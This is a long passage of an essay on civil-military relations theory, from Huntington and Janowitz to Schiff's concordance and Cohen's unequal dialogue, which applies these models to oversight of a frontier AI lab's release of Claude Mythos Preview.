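The Army's schools in the 1960s offer a partial test of the educational part of this mechanism. In *Fort Apache or Executive Suite?*, Vought and Binkley examined the curriculum of the Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers and where both men had taught. Between 1962–63 and 1966–67, teaching on counterinsurgency rose from 26 hours to 88, and strategic studies from 24 to 95. But many officers treated the new ideas as a fashion they had to follow to get promoted. Ambitious men who had joined the Special Forces or taken advisory posts soon returned to regular combat units, which now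 offered better career prospects. In 1976 General Fred Weyand, the Army's chief of staff, said the Army had made a great mistake in the Vietnam War by taking on nonmilitary tasks. If Vought and Binkley are right, the courses had little effect as long as the Army promoted officers for other things.

### What the end of the draft changed

In the 1959 text, Janowitz expected full-time professionals to matter more and temporary citizen-soldiers to matter less. This did not alarm him, because he thought the military's dependence on civilian technology would keep it part of society. He later became less confident. When he wrote *The case for a national service system* (Janowitz, 1966), the draft was under attack on college campuses and beyond, and he said the question had moved from whether to alter it to how. The United States ended the draft in 1973.

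In a 1976 article, Janowitz described what he thought was being lost as smaller volunteer forces replaced mass armies. The American and French revolutions had put into practice the new idea that a state could arm ordinary citizens and trust them. In the mass armies that followed, military service became a mark of citizenship, and excluded groups used it to claim political rights. He believed that this had helped parliamentary government in the West. The volunteer forces of the 1970s were less representative, and more of their officers came from military families. Janowitz thought that an unrepresentative officer corps weakened the military's legitimacy, though he did not think it necessarily threatened parliament. He also thought that soldiers and civilians were growing apart in their beliefs.

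The draft had kept soldiers and civilians in contact without planning, because it constantly brought in people who would soon go home. A volunteer force has to arrange that contact deliberately. Janowitz continued to argue for the citizen-soldier, for example in "The Citizen Soldier and National Service" (Air University Review, 1979). His former student James Burk later objected that he had never explained how the ideal could survive without mass mobilization for a major war. One possible answer was to include military service in a voluntary national service system, but that idea never won enough political support in the United States.

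### Where Janowitz and Huntington disagree

The political scientist Arthur Larson compared the two models in 1974 and called Huntington's "radical professionalism" and Janowitz's "pragmatic professionalism". Vought and Binkley, who adopt Larson's terms, illustrate the difference with the phrase officers attach to their advice, "from the military point of view". A radical professional gives that kind of advice and leaves the social and political consequences to civilians, while a pragmatic professional has to consider them too. Larson's pragmatic officer comes from a broadly recruited corps and studies politics, but keeps the "warrior spirit". Vought and Binkley therefore treat the pragmatic model as an extension of the radical one rather than its opposite.

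Huntington and Janowitz disagree mainly about whether purely military decisions exist. Huntington's bargain depends on them. Janowitz thought that almost any military recommendation about national policy rests on assumptions that are not entirely military and has political and economic effects. For example, a plan to bomb an enemy's supply lines depends on a guess about how the enemy's leaders will respond. If Janowitz was right, officers who claim to give purely military advice are making political judgments without examining them.

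Huntington also thought isolation protected officers' professionalism, while Janowitz expected officers who lived apart to develop grievances and interests of their own. Vought and Binkley cite a 1972 study of Army officers that gives Janowitz's worry some support. In it, 85 percent thought the press was biased against them, and over two-thirds thought the public took a negative view of the Army's part in Vietnam. But the country still had a draft in 1972, so a steady supply of civilians had not prevented the estrangement. The officers may also have been right about public opinion, and soldiers can learn what the public thinks through contact with civilians and still dislike it.

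### What both models leave to professionalism

Janowitz agreed with Huntington that officers must stay out of partisan politics. Feaver's 1996 critique mainly targeted their shared trust in professionalism. He argued that Janowitz's school, despite its disagreements with Huntington, gives essentially the same account of how civilians control an army. Both models rely mostly on officers to restrain themselves, though Huntington's officers learn restraint through autonomy and Janowitz's through shared values and honor. Neither model offers much guidance on what civilians should do if that restraint fails.

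Janowitz's version is somewhat less exposed to this criticism because it includes civilian oversight, an outside check. It is also easier to test, because researchers can measure officers' social origins, schooling and contact with civilians independently of whether they obey. The argument would become circular only if a defender claimed that any officer who disobeyed had not really absorbed civilian values.

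### Would integration bring in party politics?

Officers who share civilian values may also take sides in civilian political disputes. Popescu (2019), in *Pragmatism and Practicality*, worried that moving away from Huntington would further politicize the military, and that the pragmatic approach does not settle who should make the major strategic decisions in a war. Coletta and Crosbie (2022), in *Janowitz and Huntington—Better Together*, wanted to keep Huntington alongside Janowitz because autonomy helps officers keep giving frank expert advice during political fights, whichever party holds the White House.

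Nielsen and Liebert (2023) replied in *The Utility of Janowitz's Political Awareness in Officer Education* that Coletta and Crosbie exaggerate how far political and military affairs can be separated. Officers can also know about politics without taking sides. An officer who understands how a deployment will look to voters may be better at avoiding a partisan trap than one who has never thought about it.

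That reply works as long as the parties agree on the basic rules, such as who won an election and what the courts may decide. Officers can then share the values the parties have in common and ignore the rest. If the parties dispute the rules themselves, officers can no longer rely on shared values to decide what to do. Huntington's instruction to obey the lawful government is clearer then, although it too depends on agreement about which government is lawful.

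### Would it make armies worse at fighting?

An army needs cohesion and a willingness to face danger, and it may lose some of both if it adopts the values of a society that puts the individual first. In 1978, Vought and Binkley feared an army so sensitive to shifts in public opinion that it could no longer fully serve the public. They also thought civilian values were eroding the army's cohesion.

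Janowitz argued that combat limits how civilian an army can become. However automated its weapons are, it still needs people who will submit to military authority and keep fighting after the first exchange of fire. Deterrence needs such people too, because a threat works only if the enemy believes it. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks he wanted to turn soldiers into civilians. But it also means that integration has to stop somewhere, and he gave no clear way to tell where.

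Some of Janowitz's defenders think that integration makes armies more effective. In a 2020 talk published by The Trebuchet, Suzanne Nielsen argued that Huntington's officer speaks only of managing violence and his statesman only of political objectives, so neither connects the two. She thought the disappointing results in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya had many causes, but that they were still a reason to give officers more political education. Vought and Binkley partly support her, because they blamed the Army's decline on its retreat into a narrow concern with destroying the enemy, the opposite of what Janowitz recommended, as well as on weaker cohesion.

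### Would the government of the day capture the officers?

Huntington's deeper objection was that officers who gain power by fitting in will adapt to any ideology, becoming "good liberals, good fascists, or good communists, but poor professionals". A government that controls the academies, recruitment and promotions could turn integration into subjective control by teaching its own program as the nation's values.

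The best protection against this is many channels. Officers also hear from their families, universities, newspapers, legislators and neighbors, and a government in a free country controls few of these. West Germany's postwar ideal of the "citizen in uniform" relied on a similar tie between soldiers and a democratic society. To capture a well-integrated officer corps, a government would first have to capture much of the society around it. Some governments have done that, and integration then helps little, because officers in close touch with a captured society absorb its beliefs. A separate corps with its own code might hold out longer, though the German officers of the 1930s are a discouraging example.

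### What integration needs

Integration needs channels that bring public values into the group and keep working when nobody is paying attention to them. The draft was one such channel, and Janowitz never found a full replacement. A small group of volunteers with rare skills would need to replace it by recruiting beyond the usual schools and social circles, moving people in and out of public service, and giving outsiders a say over training and standards. The group also has to share information with outsiders, since Janowitz expected officers to accept control from civilians who understood their work.

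The institutions at the other end of those channels have to represent the whole public. A president's office represents whoever won the last election, and an industry association represents its members. Legislatures in which the opposition has real power come closer, as do courts and public bodies whose members were appointed by different people. Commissioning technology executives as Army officers creates a kind of contact, but with one branch of government rather than with the public.

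Finally, the group has to be willing to change. The officers at the staff college attended the classes and learned the vocabulary, but many went on as before. People who are sure that outsiders don't understand their work can likewise treat public opinion as something to manage. Promotions are probably a better test of willingness than courses or public statements, because they show what the group rewards.

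Applying Janowitz's idea of integration to Claude Mythos Preview means asking who took part in Anthropic's decisions and what standards they used, as well as who had the right to decide. Janowitz would have expected the staff to think about the political effects of a release, and the rule that partners could use the model only for cybersecurity resembles his preference for minimum force. But Anthropic's links to the public were weak. It ran its 24-hour February review itself. The officials it later talked to worked for one administration, and most of the first organizations to receive the model were technology companies or maintainers of critical software. None of the known participants was there specifically to represent the people who depend on that software. An integrated lab would have let outsiders help set the standards for the February review and would have explained to a legislature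 or a mixed public body why 24 hours was long enough. Its staff would also have needed to be ready to change the plan in response.

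## Later revisions: concordance, unequal dialogue and shared responsibility

Huntington and Janowitz both relied mostly on officers to restrain themselves, and both wrote mainly about an American army that had never seized power. Later scholars changed one or the other of those starting points. The political scientist Rebecca Schiff wanted a theory that also fit countries where coups occur, and she included ordinary citizens in it. The military historian Eliot Cohen wanted civilian leaders to question their generals far more than Huntington advised.

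### Agreement instead of separation

Schiff published her "concordance theory" in a 1995 article and expanded it in a 2009 book, *The Military and Domestic Politics*. *Civil-Military Relations and Concordance Theory* (Anderson, 1998) describes her two complaints about the view that soldiers and civilians should keep to separate spheres. The first is that scholars derived this view from the American experience and then recommended it to countries with very different histories. The second is that they concentrated on institutions and neglected culture.

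In her own theory, the partners are the military, the political elites and the citizenry. The political elites are whoever directs the armed forces, which could be a cabinet, a parliament, a party leader or a monarch. The country does not have to be a democracy. The partners need to agree on four matters, which Schiff calls indicators.

- The social composition of the officer corps. It does not have to mirror the country as long as the partners accept it. Pitafi (2021), in *Concordance and Islamization in Civil-Military Relations*, gives Schiff's example of India's Sikhs, who make up 2.5 percent of the population but at least 10 percent of the officers.
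- The political decision-making process. This means the channels through which a country settles its military's budget, size, equipment and structure. A closed cabinet will do as well as an open parliament.
- The recruitment method. Coercive recruitment forces soldiers and supplies out of an unwilling population. Persuasive recruitment depends on people believing that the country needs their service, so even a draft can be persuasive if citizens accept it.
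- The military style. Schiff means how the armed forces look, what ethos drives them and what people think of them. Israeli infantry uniforms are sloppy by the standards of Janowitz's American professional, but she thinks they suit Israeli culture.

Schiff predicted that if the partners agree on all this, "domestic military intervention is less likely to occur", whether or not the military is separate from civilian life. The American separation of the two is then only one possible form of agreement. She counts as intervention both coups and lesser acts, such as an army's threat not to defend the government against a revolt unless the army gets its way.

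Concordance, like Janowitz's integration, relies on shared values, but it does not require officers to resemble the rest of society. Schiff would accept a distinct officer caste if everyone else was content with it. She would also accept Huntington's bargain if the military, political leaders and citizens all wanted it. By her standard, the Canadian officers in Kasurak's study had a problem because they believed in objective control and their civilian counterparts did not.

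### India and Pakistan

Schiff's main contrast is between India and Pakistan, which divided the British Indian Army between them when the British left in 1947. India's army has never taken power, but Pakistan's did in 1958, 1977 and 1999.

Schiff (2009), in *From military professionalism to coup d'etat*, attributes India's record to agreement among the three partners and Pakistan's to the alienation of the Bengalis. They lived in East Pakistan, which had more than half of the country's people, while Punjabis from the west dominated the army. Schiff particularly blames Ayub Khan, the general who led the 1958 coup. East Pakistan broke away in 1971 and became Bangladesh. In her account, Pakistan's generals and politicians never regained the domestic credibility they needed to work with other groups.

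The recruitment evidence complicates this contrast, because the two armies recruited in similar ways despite their very different political histories. After the uprising of 1857, the British recruited mainly from Punjab and a few other areas that had not rebelled, and later justified this by calling the men from these areas "martial races". Business Standard's *That meddlesome Punjabi army*, a review of a book by Steven Wilkinson, reports that both countries kept such policies long after independence. India did so even when it expanded its army after its 1962 war with China.

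Schiff could reply that acceptance matters, not composition, and that Indians accepted their army while Bengalis rejected Pakistan's. She may be right, but a researcher would need evidence of that acceptance other than the absence of a coup. It is also unclear whose acceptance counts. Pitafi notes that Schiff seems to treat the citizenry as a single unit, although Hindus, Muslims and Christians in India might feel differently about an army with so many Sikh officers.

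Bengali alienation also cannot have been an active disagreement inside Pakistan during the coups of 1977 and 1999, because most Bengalis had been citizens of Bangladesh since 1971. The earlier conflict may have left Pakistan's generals with a habit of ruling, but that is a different explanation from a current dispute over officers, recruits and budgets.

### Can anyone measure agreement before a coup?

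Schiff answered one critic, Richard Wells, in 1996 and another, Zulfiqar Ali, in 2015. The dispute with Ali is more useful here because it was partly about polls. According to Ali, Gallup found that about 75 percent of Pakistan's urban population approved of the 1999 coup, and more than 70 percent of the public had supported the removal of governments in 1990, 1993 and 1997. Ali concluded that the army could intervene with public support, which seemed to contradict Schiff.

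In her reply, *Concordance Theory in Pakistan*, Schiff again pointed to the Bengalis. By Ali's account, she also discounted the polls, arguing that a public with strict censorship, low literacy and few women taking part in politics is an "obedient population" whose approval does not count as agreement. Ali objected that this idea does not appear in her major work. He added that Pakistan had more than twenty news channels and a literacy rate of about 60 percent. Most coups happen in countries that would fail Schiff's test, so excluding them would mean her theory could explain little about the places where it is most needed.

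Ali is probably right that Schiff added the exclusion to save the theory, but his polls do not refute the theory. Schiff requires three partners to agree, and in October 1999 two of them plainly did not, since the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had just tried to dismiss the army chief, Pervez Musharraf. Approval of a coup also does not reveal what people think about how an army chooses its officers. Pakistan in 1999 fits well with a proposal by Anderson, a US Army major who tested the theory on Argentina. Under this proposal, disagreement between any two partners can be enough to bring on a coup attempt, and the risk rises further when citizens side with the soldiers against the politicians.

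Almost any coup would fit concordance theory. Soldiers who overthrow a government always disagree with it about something, so a researcher who starts from a coup can always find discord. Pitafi's comparison of Pakistan's 1999 coup with Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is an example. Pitafi infers from the Pakistani coup that concordance was lacking beforehand, and then looks for the disagreements. In Turkey, Pitafi found agreement mainly between the government and much of the public, but not the military, and counted the coup's failure as support for the theory. But a failed coup is still an intervention, which Schiff had predicted agreement would make less likely.

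The absence of coups is just as poor a guide. *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) notes that the United States has seen no significant coup attempt since the Newburgh Conspiracy of 1783, when unpaid officers pressured Congress. Yet nearly every secretary of defense since 1989 has taken office believing that relations with the military had become unbalanced under his predecessor. Americans have apparently avoided coups despite considerable disagreement. Schiff could reply that these disagreements did not concern her four indicators, but one of the indicators includes the military budget, which Americans argue about every year.

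Anderson's study of Argentina is a fairer test because it covers the same country before and after the return to democracy in 1983. He classed recruitment as persuasive in both periods, so it cannot explain why the coups stopped. Officers revolted three times under President Raúl Alfonsín over trials for human rights abuses, which none of the four indicators clearly covers. The next president, Carlos Menem, cut the military's budget and size and moved control of its spending to the economics ministry. Officers disliked this but seem to have accepted it. Anderson concluded that Huntington's approach better explained how Argentina's civilians gained control, and that a modified concordance theory might help explain how they keep it.

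In principle, researchers could measure agreement independently. They would ask officers, politicians and citizens in several countries the same questions about each indicator, decide in advance how much disagreement counts as discord, and then wait to see where soldiers intervened. Anderson suggested simpler questions, such as whether the partners agree on the military's role and on how civilians should control it. He would have put them only to elites, because ordinary citizens rarely negotiate with generals. That would be more practical, but it would leave out most of the citizenry, the partner that Schiff had added. Neither Anderson nor Pitafi ran a survey of this kind. Without one, concordance is more useful as a list of subjects to negotiate than as a way to predict coups.

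### Cohen's unequal dialogue

Schiff does not settle who decides when the partners disagree, but Cohen gives the civilian the final say in what he called an "unequal dialogue". In *Supreme Command* (2002), he attacked what he called the "normal theory" of civil-military relations, roughly Huntington's objective control. He studied Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, and argued that they succeeded in war partly because they meddled. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* gives two of his reasons. Close involvement keeps military operations tied to political aims, and continuous discussion lets both sides adjust as the war changes.

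Lincoln is a good test because he involved himself in how the army carried out Grant's orders, yet many people remember him as the president who found the right general and left him alone. In April 1864 he wrote to Ulysses S. Grant that he neither knew nor sought to know the details of Grant's plans. But Lincoln already knew a lot about Grant. The year before, the War Department had sent Charles Dana, a former newspaper editor, to Grant's headquarters, officially to look into the soldiers' pay but really to report on the general. Lincoln also spent long hours in the War Department's telegraph office reading messages from the front. In August 1864 Grant ordered his forces to pursue a Confederate army that had recently threatened Washington. Lincoln told him that the order was right but that nobody in Washington would carry it out unless Grant would "watch it every day, and hour, and force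 it".

Under Huntington's bargain, a president who did this would be overstepping. Cohen would let a president ask about anything, including tactics, and overrule the answer. The president need not do so often, and Lincoln frequently let Grant have his way.

Cohen's evidence is weakened by his choice of leaders famous for success. Hitler also interfered constantly with his generals, with disastrous results. Cohen's four cases show that civilian meddling can accompany victory, which disproves the idea that it always does harm, but they don't show that the average politician would do better by meddling. The Strategy Bridge mentions two less flattering examples: Donald Rumsfeld's reputation for browbeating senior officers early in the Iraq War, and the charge that the Obama administration micromanaged troop levels in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan.

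The dialogue also depends on honest answers, since civilians get much of their information from the officers they are questioning. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, President Kennedy prepared notes for a discussion with his military chiefs. He wanted their professional view without fear or hesitation, and also expected them to help him "fit military requirements into the over-all context of any situation". The essay describes an officer who fell short of this. Before a meeting with White House staff, she warned its author that civilians didn't understand the military. The staff then asked her reasonable questions for nearly 90 minutes, and she failed to answer them.

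The essay concludes from experiences like this that officers have to earn autonomy and keep earning it. This reverses Huntington's order, in which civilians grant autonomy first and expect professional behavior to follow. According to Donnelly (2016), the American defense establishment has endorsed the energetic civilian oversight that Cohen advised but still behaves much as Huntington recommended.

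### Shared responsibility and the importance of norms

In 1999 Douglas Bland, a Canadian scholar and former officer, proposed a theory of civilian control based on "the sharing of responsibility for control" (quoted in Pitafi). Civilian leaders are responsible for some aspects of control and officers for others, under rules and habits that both accept and that differ from country to country. Schiff credited Bland with taking culture seriously but complained that he still wanted distinct civil and military institutions. This separation may be an advantage when applying the theory to AI companies, because two organizations can share a duty without merging.

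Sharing responsibility also creates the risk that each side will leave the hard part to the other, as General McChrystal and the civilians did in the Afghan review of 2009. Bland's approach probably works only if the two sides agree beforehand who answers for each decision.

Bland's rules would rest largely on norms, and Feaver has come to give norms more weight too. After criticizing both older models in 1996, Feaver developed a principal-agent account, in which civilians choose how closely to monitor officers, and officers consider the chance of detection and punishment, among other things, when deciding whether to comply. In 2025, Feaver judged that his 1996 article had been right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice. He had learned from thirty years of American experience how much depends on norms. He now wants scholars to work on strengthening the norms that build trust in daily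 dealings between officers and civilians.

This brings Feaver somewhat closer to Huntington and Janowitz, whom he criticized, because a norm works through what officers believe. But norms and monitoring can support each other. An officer who accepts that civilians have a right to be wrong is more likely to answer their questions fully, and civilians who get full answers have less reason to monitor intrusively. American officers have had generations to absorb that norm, while AI researchers have had only a few years, and nobody has asked them to adopt it as a condition of the job.

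### What the partners would have to agree on at a lab

Schiff has extended her theory beyond armies. According to the publisher's description, her 2009 book also explores "corporate concordance", and the last chapter moves from the military-industrial complex to corporate philanthropy. For frontier AI, the three partners would be the labs, public authority and citizens. Intervention would mean a lab using its models, or threatening to withhold them, to force a decision that belongs to public authority. The counterparts of the four indicators below are extrapolated from her account of armies.

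| Indicator | What the partners settle about an army | What they would settle about a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Social composition | Who becomes an officer | Whom the lab hires, including from which countries |
| Decision-making | Who sets the budget, size and equipment | Who decides which models to train and who may use them |
| Recruitment | Whether service rests on force or consent | How the lab attracts staff, and whether the people who supply its data consent |
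| Style | Uniforms, rituals and ethos | How the lab talks about its products and their dangers, and how much it publishes |

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed on at least the first two. The June directive on foreign nationals concerned both who may work at a lab and who may buy from it. On decision-making, they disagreed in April about who should have access to Claude Mythos Preview. They may have reached some agreement before access widened in June, but any agreement covered only that release and did not settle who would decide the next one.

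The recruitment indicator fits labs less well, because they conscript nobody. But Schiff's category of coercive recruitment covers supplies as well as soldiers. Writers and artists who object to labs training models on their work without permission could reasonably say they are supplying the industry against their will. Style is the hardest indicator to assess, as it was for Anderson in Argentina. A company's announcement that its own product is too dangerous to release will strike some people as candid and others as advertising.

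Citizens' agreement is the easiest to look for, since pollsters already ask about AI. In a large survey of American adults that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, about six in ten had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. More of them worried that the government would do too little than too much. So neither a lab that wanted to decide alone nor officials who wanted to take over could claim to have the public's trust.

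These answers are a rough measure at best, because Pew did the interviews in 2024, well before Mythos, and general distrust doesn't show who people think should approve a release. Schiff's argument with Ali raises a further difficulty: if only an informed public can agree to anything, the public could hardly have agreed to Anthropic's handling of Mythos, because almost nobody outside the company and its partners could examine the model. To be informed, the public would have needed reports from testers who did not work for Anthropic.

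Concordance is also a flawed goal for labs because Schiff's partners can reach it under any form of government. A president, a compliant lab and a contented majority might agree to bypass the courts and silence the opposition, and the arrangement would look stable by Schiff's test. A version that protected democracy would have to count the courts and the legislature, including the opposition, as part of public authority and require their agreement too.

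### What an official could have asked about Mythos

Under Huntington's division, officials would have left the testing of Mythos to Anthropic and decided who should get the model. An official following Cohen would have asked about both, starting before the first employee used it in February 2026:

- What would reviewers have had to find during the 24-hour review to stop the internal release, and who could have stopped it?
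- Which employees have access, and how would the company find out if one of them used the model to break into someone's computers?
- How confident is the company in each of its safety findings? The Strategy Bridge notes that intelligence agencies rate their assessments as high, medium or low confidence, while senior officers tend to offer only their "best military advice".
- Why these launch partners? What would defenders lose if the company halved the list, and what would attackers gain if it doubled?
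- How did the company calculate that it had enough computing power for everyone, and who would have to wait if it was wrong?

The official would ask again as circumstances changed. By June, they could sensibly have asked how many of the flaws the first partners had found were now fixed. A good answer might have persuaded the official to accept Anthropic's plan unchanged, as Lincoln often accepted Grant's.

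Lincoln had two advantages that an official in 2026 lacked. He could dismiss a general, but no official could dismiss Anthropic's reviewers. The company could also decline to answer officials' questions unless a law or contract required it to. Lincoln's second advantage was Dana, who could observe a general's decisions firsthand. Government testers had examined Mythos before the April announcement, but testing a model doesn't let officials observe the company's decisions about it. Without that access, they have to rely on what the company tells them or on outsiders such as Amazon Web Services, reportedly the source of the warning about Fable 5 in June.

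The government's response to that warning was unequal, but it left little room for dialogue. Officials reportedly gave no specifics, so Anthropic could not correct them if they were mistaken or fix the problem quickly if they were right.

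## Whether objective control was ever practised

Rebecca Schiff and Eliot Cohen wrote as if objective control were the usual American arrangement. Schiff complained that scholars had exported it to other countries, and Cohen called it the "normal theory". Huntington was less sure that the United States had it. He thought the country had come close in the decades after the Civil War, when few people took much interest in the army, and that the Constitution hindered objective control.

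### Two masters under one Constitution

In a 1956 article, Huntington argued that the American Constitution obstructs civilian control, contrary to the common view that civilian control is one of its basic principles. The framers cared a great deal about civil supremacy, but they provided for it in the only form they knew. America had no professional officer corps in 1787, and the framers expected citizens to take up arms for a while and then go home. They therefore worried mainly about which part of the government would command these citizens, and they divided the power between several. Congress raises and pays for the army, the president commands it, and the states share control of the militia.

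This division makes it hard for one branch to turn the army against another. It also lets officers who dislike a president's decision appeal to someone else. Huntington cited a 1949 law that let the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, take their own recommendations to Congress after informing the secretary of defense. Congress sometimes voted more money than the president wanted, for the Air Force in 1948 and 1949 and for the Marine Corps in 1955. In three such cases the president refused to spend the extra money, a refusal Huntington thought unconstitutional. A service chief who stayed out of these fights could lose money to one who didn't. Huntington concluded that the separation of powers keeps drawing military leaders into political conflicts. He repeated the argument in *The Soldier and the State* under the heading "The constitutional absence of objective civilian control".

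After the Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant, the commanding general, was caught in a fight between President Andrew Johnson and Congress over how to treat the defeated South. Kori Schake, a defense scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, tells the story in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *Civil-Military Relations Under Trump, With Kori Schake* (2025). Grant was in Johnson's way, so Johnson tried to send him to Mexico with a negotiating team. Grant refused, saying that the president had no right to give him non-military orders. Johnson then pushed out the secretary of war and gave Grant that job as well. Congress had passed a law to protect the secretary, and Grant risked five years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he stayed in the post, which he gave up. Schake reads this as Grant's judgment that Congress has the higher authority over the army in peacetime.

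That judgment was probably right, but it wasn't neutral. Two legitimate authorities had given Grant incompatible instructions, and obeying either would help one side in the country's largest political dispute. Within months the party that controlled Congress nominated him for president, and he kept his commission until the morning of his inauguration. An AI lab facing a presidential order that conflicted with a statute would be in a similar position.

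### The army that was supposed to be isolated

Huntington traced American military professionalism to the army's isolation after the Civil War. He called those years the army's "dark ages" and also the most creative in its history.

In *The Alleged Isolation of US Army Officers in the Late 19th Century*, Gates (1980) used the Army adjutant general's annual reports on where officers were serving to find that 17 to 44 percent were in the settled East. Many of the rest lived in places like Omaha, St. Paul and San Antonio, at a time when only 100 American cities had more than 20,000 people. Others were on detached duty, often working alongside civilians. Huntington had thought that officers, being middle class, belonged to no particular social group. Gates argued that they had more in common with the ruling elite than with anyone else and socialized with it, even on the frontier.

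The range is wide, and at the low end five officers in six were outside the East. A count of postings also can't show what officers read or believed, and Huntington had claimed that they were intellectually isolated too. He wrote that West Point gradually lost touch with the rest of American education. But the count does weaken his causal argument, because the army became professional while many of its officers were living among civilians. *Darkness and Light*, a chapter of the US Army's own history, says the Army developed professionally "despite" its relative isolation, whereas Huntington thought it did so because of that isolation.

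Officers disagreed about whether they should form a separate caste. Risa Brooks traces Huntington's position to General Emory Upton, who admired Prussia and wanted a standing professional force with authority over military operations. A later general, John Palmer, thought that giving career soldiers a monopoly on command would betray George Washington's citizen army. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff in the Second World War, drew on Palmer when he argued for universal military training. Yet Marshall is one of the men Huntington's admirers usually cite as a model of the apolitical professional.

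### Feaver's test against the Cold War

Huntington predicted that the United States could not match the Soviet threat for long without becoming more conservative. Peter Feaver checked this prediction in *Armed Servants* (2003). By Owens's summary, he found that the United States prevailed even though its society had almost certainly become more individualistic and more hostile to state power since Huntington wrote.

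Feaver also checked whether objective control had produced this success. If it had, civilians would have left the military alone and officers would have kept to their profession. Feaver found the reverse on many of the indicators Huntington had called critical. The military became more civilian in character, officers became more political, and civilians habitually intruded into military matters.

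General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded in Korea, is the most famous example of a political officer in these years. President Truman's basic guidance was to avoid bringing China into the war. MacArthur pushed north anyway, gave press conferences after Truman had told him to clear his public statements with the State Department, and criticized the president's strategy in a letter to the Republican leader in the House. Truman dismissed him. Schake thinks it mattered that the Joint Chiefs and Marshall, by then secretary of defense, supported the decision, because MacArthur was more popular than the president. Congress then invited MacArthur to address a joint session, giving him the kind of second audience that Huntington complained about in 1956.

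A defender of Huntington can say that the Soviet Union's own weaknesses had a lot to do with the outcome, so American survival doesn't prove that American forces were as good as they could have been. That seems fair. The defender can also say that Feaver's findings can't show that objective control failed, since by his account civilians never adopted it. This is also true, but it concedes a good deal, because for about forty years the United States kept up something like the "transmutation" Huntington had warned against, and its army stayed strong and obedient.

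Hooker (2003), an Army colonel, reached a similar view in *Soldiers of the State*. He thought the talk of a crisis in civilian control was overwrought, but he also wrote that the military's absence from the politics of policy has always been "largely a myth". Generals from Zachary Taylor to MacArthur had sought the presidency while on active duty. Hooker was impressed that civilians kept winning. President Clinton cut the forces below the level that General Colin Powell had recommended, kept troops in Bosnia well past his own deadline, and put off buying new equipment to pay for operations that the Joint Chiefs had often opposed. The chiefs argued and then complied. The historian Andrew Bacevich thought Clinton had to cajole and appease his generals during those years. Hooker thought Bacevich badly overreached, but neither described separate military and political spheres.

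### The Afghanistan review of 2009

The general at the center of President Obama's review of the Afghan war later said he had been applying Huntington's model.

Obama's Afghanistan policy began more or less as Huntington would have wanted. In March 2009 Obama said his objective was to disrupt, dismantle and defeat al-Qaeda in Pakistan and Afghanistan and keep it from returning. In June he gave General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander, sixty days to assess the situation. But McChrystal's report of 31 August was mostly about the Taliban insurgency rather than al-Qaeda, which by American intelligence estimates had only about 100 members in Afghanistan. He warned that the mission would probably fail without adequate resources for a counterinsurgency campaign, and asked for 40,000 more troops.

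In the meetings that followed, civilians repeatedly pointed out that the Afghan government, to which the Americans would eventually have to hand over the country, was corrupt, and that Pakistan was giving the Taliban a refuge. Brooks, who reconstructs the review from memoirs and journalists' accounts, finds that the senior officers tended to gloss over both problems and concentrate on how to run the campaign. In 2017 another American commander in Afghanistan, General John Nicholson, said that commanders had earlier failed to understand these same two problems.

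On 8 October, officials asked McChrystal what he meant by "defeat", a word he had used about the Taliban fourteen times in his report. He said he really meant "degrade". They asked whether degrading the Taliban would take fewer troops, and he said he still needed 40,000. The next day, his briefing slide defined "defeat" as the point at which the Taliban could no longer threaten the government. McChrystal had changed the goal, which was for the civilians to choose, without changing the number of troops he said he needed.

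Vice President Joe Biden preferred a smaller effort, in which special forces and drones would hunt al-Qaeda and some extra troops would train Afghans. McChrystal dismissed this in two pages. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, developed a compromise that needed 10,000 to 20,000 troops. His superior, Admiral Michael Mullen, reportedly disliked it so much that he barred it from leaving the Pentagon.

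Meanwhile, the argument was becoming public. General David Petraeus, McChrystal's superior, argued for a full counterinsurgency campaign in an interview with a newspaper columnist, and Mullen endorsed one in testimony to the Senate. The Washington Post obtained McChrystal's assessment. According to Secretary of Defense Robert Gates, it came from someone on McChrystal's staff. When an audience in London asked McChrystal whether he would support a plan focused on al-Qaeda, he said no. Obama remarked during the review that the military had been pressuring him, and Mullen reportedly answered, "We would never do that." In late November Obama approved 30,000 troops, who would begin to leave in July 2011. The troops weakened the Taliban's control of the south but did little to stabilize the Afghan state.

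In 2019 McChrystal recalled telling his staff "We don't own this war" and saying that they were going to use "the Sam Huntington model". Brooks accepts this account and blames the model for much of the trouble. A defender of the model would reply that the leak, the interviews and the suppressed option all broke Huntington's rules. Each side seems to be right about part of the episode, because the generals followed Huntington in leaving the larger purpose to someone else but ignored him when their plan was in danger.

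McChrystal also saw a benefit in Huntington's model. He thought it would have been shrewder to report that the calculations showed a need for 40,000 troops, ask for none, and do his best. He didn't, because Huntington wants an officer to say honestly what a job needs. Critics of the model tend to overlook this benefit.

The episode supports only limited conclusions. A podcast remark ten years later is weak evidence of what McChrystal believed at the time, and people who take part in a policy fight have reasons to remember it favorably. Both sides also included officers and civilians. Cartwright, an officer, helped Biden, while Gates, a civilian, sided with McChrystal. The head of the Marine Corps worried that the debate was about troop numbers instead of the mission. These divisions look more like Janowitz's divided officer corps than Huntington's single military mind.

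### Half a bargain

Civilians have sometimes given the military autonomy without the other terms of Huntington's exchange. In Small Wars Journal, the Army historian Robert Williams argues that Congress let the Army decide what kind of war to prepare for. After Vietnam, the Army chose large-scale ground combat, became very good at it, and tested itself in exercises it had designed. It won the 1991 Gulf War quickly but was unready for the later insurgencies in Afghanistan and Iraq. Huntington would have called the choice of which wars to prepare for a policy decision, so civilians gave up more control than he advised.

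Donald Trump's first term departed from Huntington's exchange in a different way, giving officers autonomy without protection from party politics. In 2017 he went months without talking to his top commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan, whom he had left to run their own operations. He also spoke to troops at a Florida air base about their votes for him, and urged a military audience to lobby Congress for his legislation.

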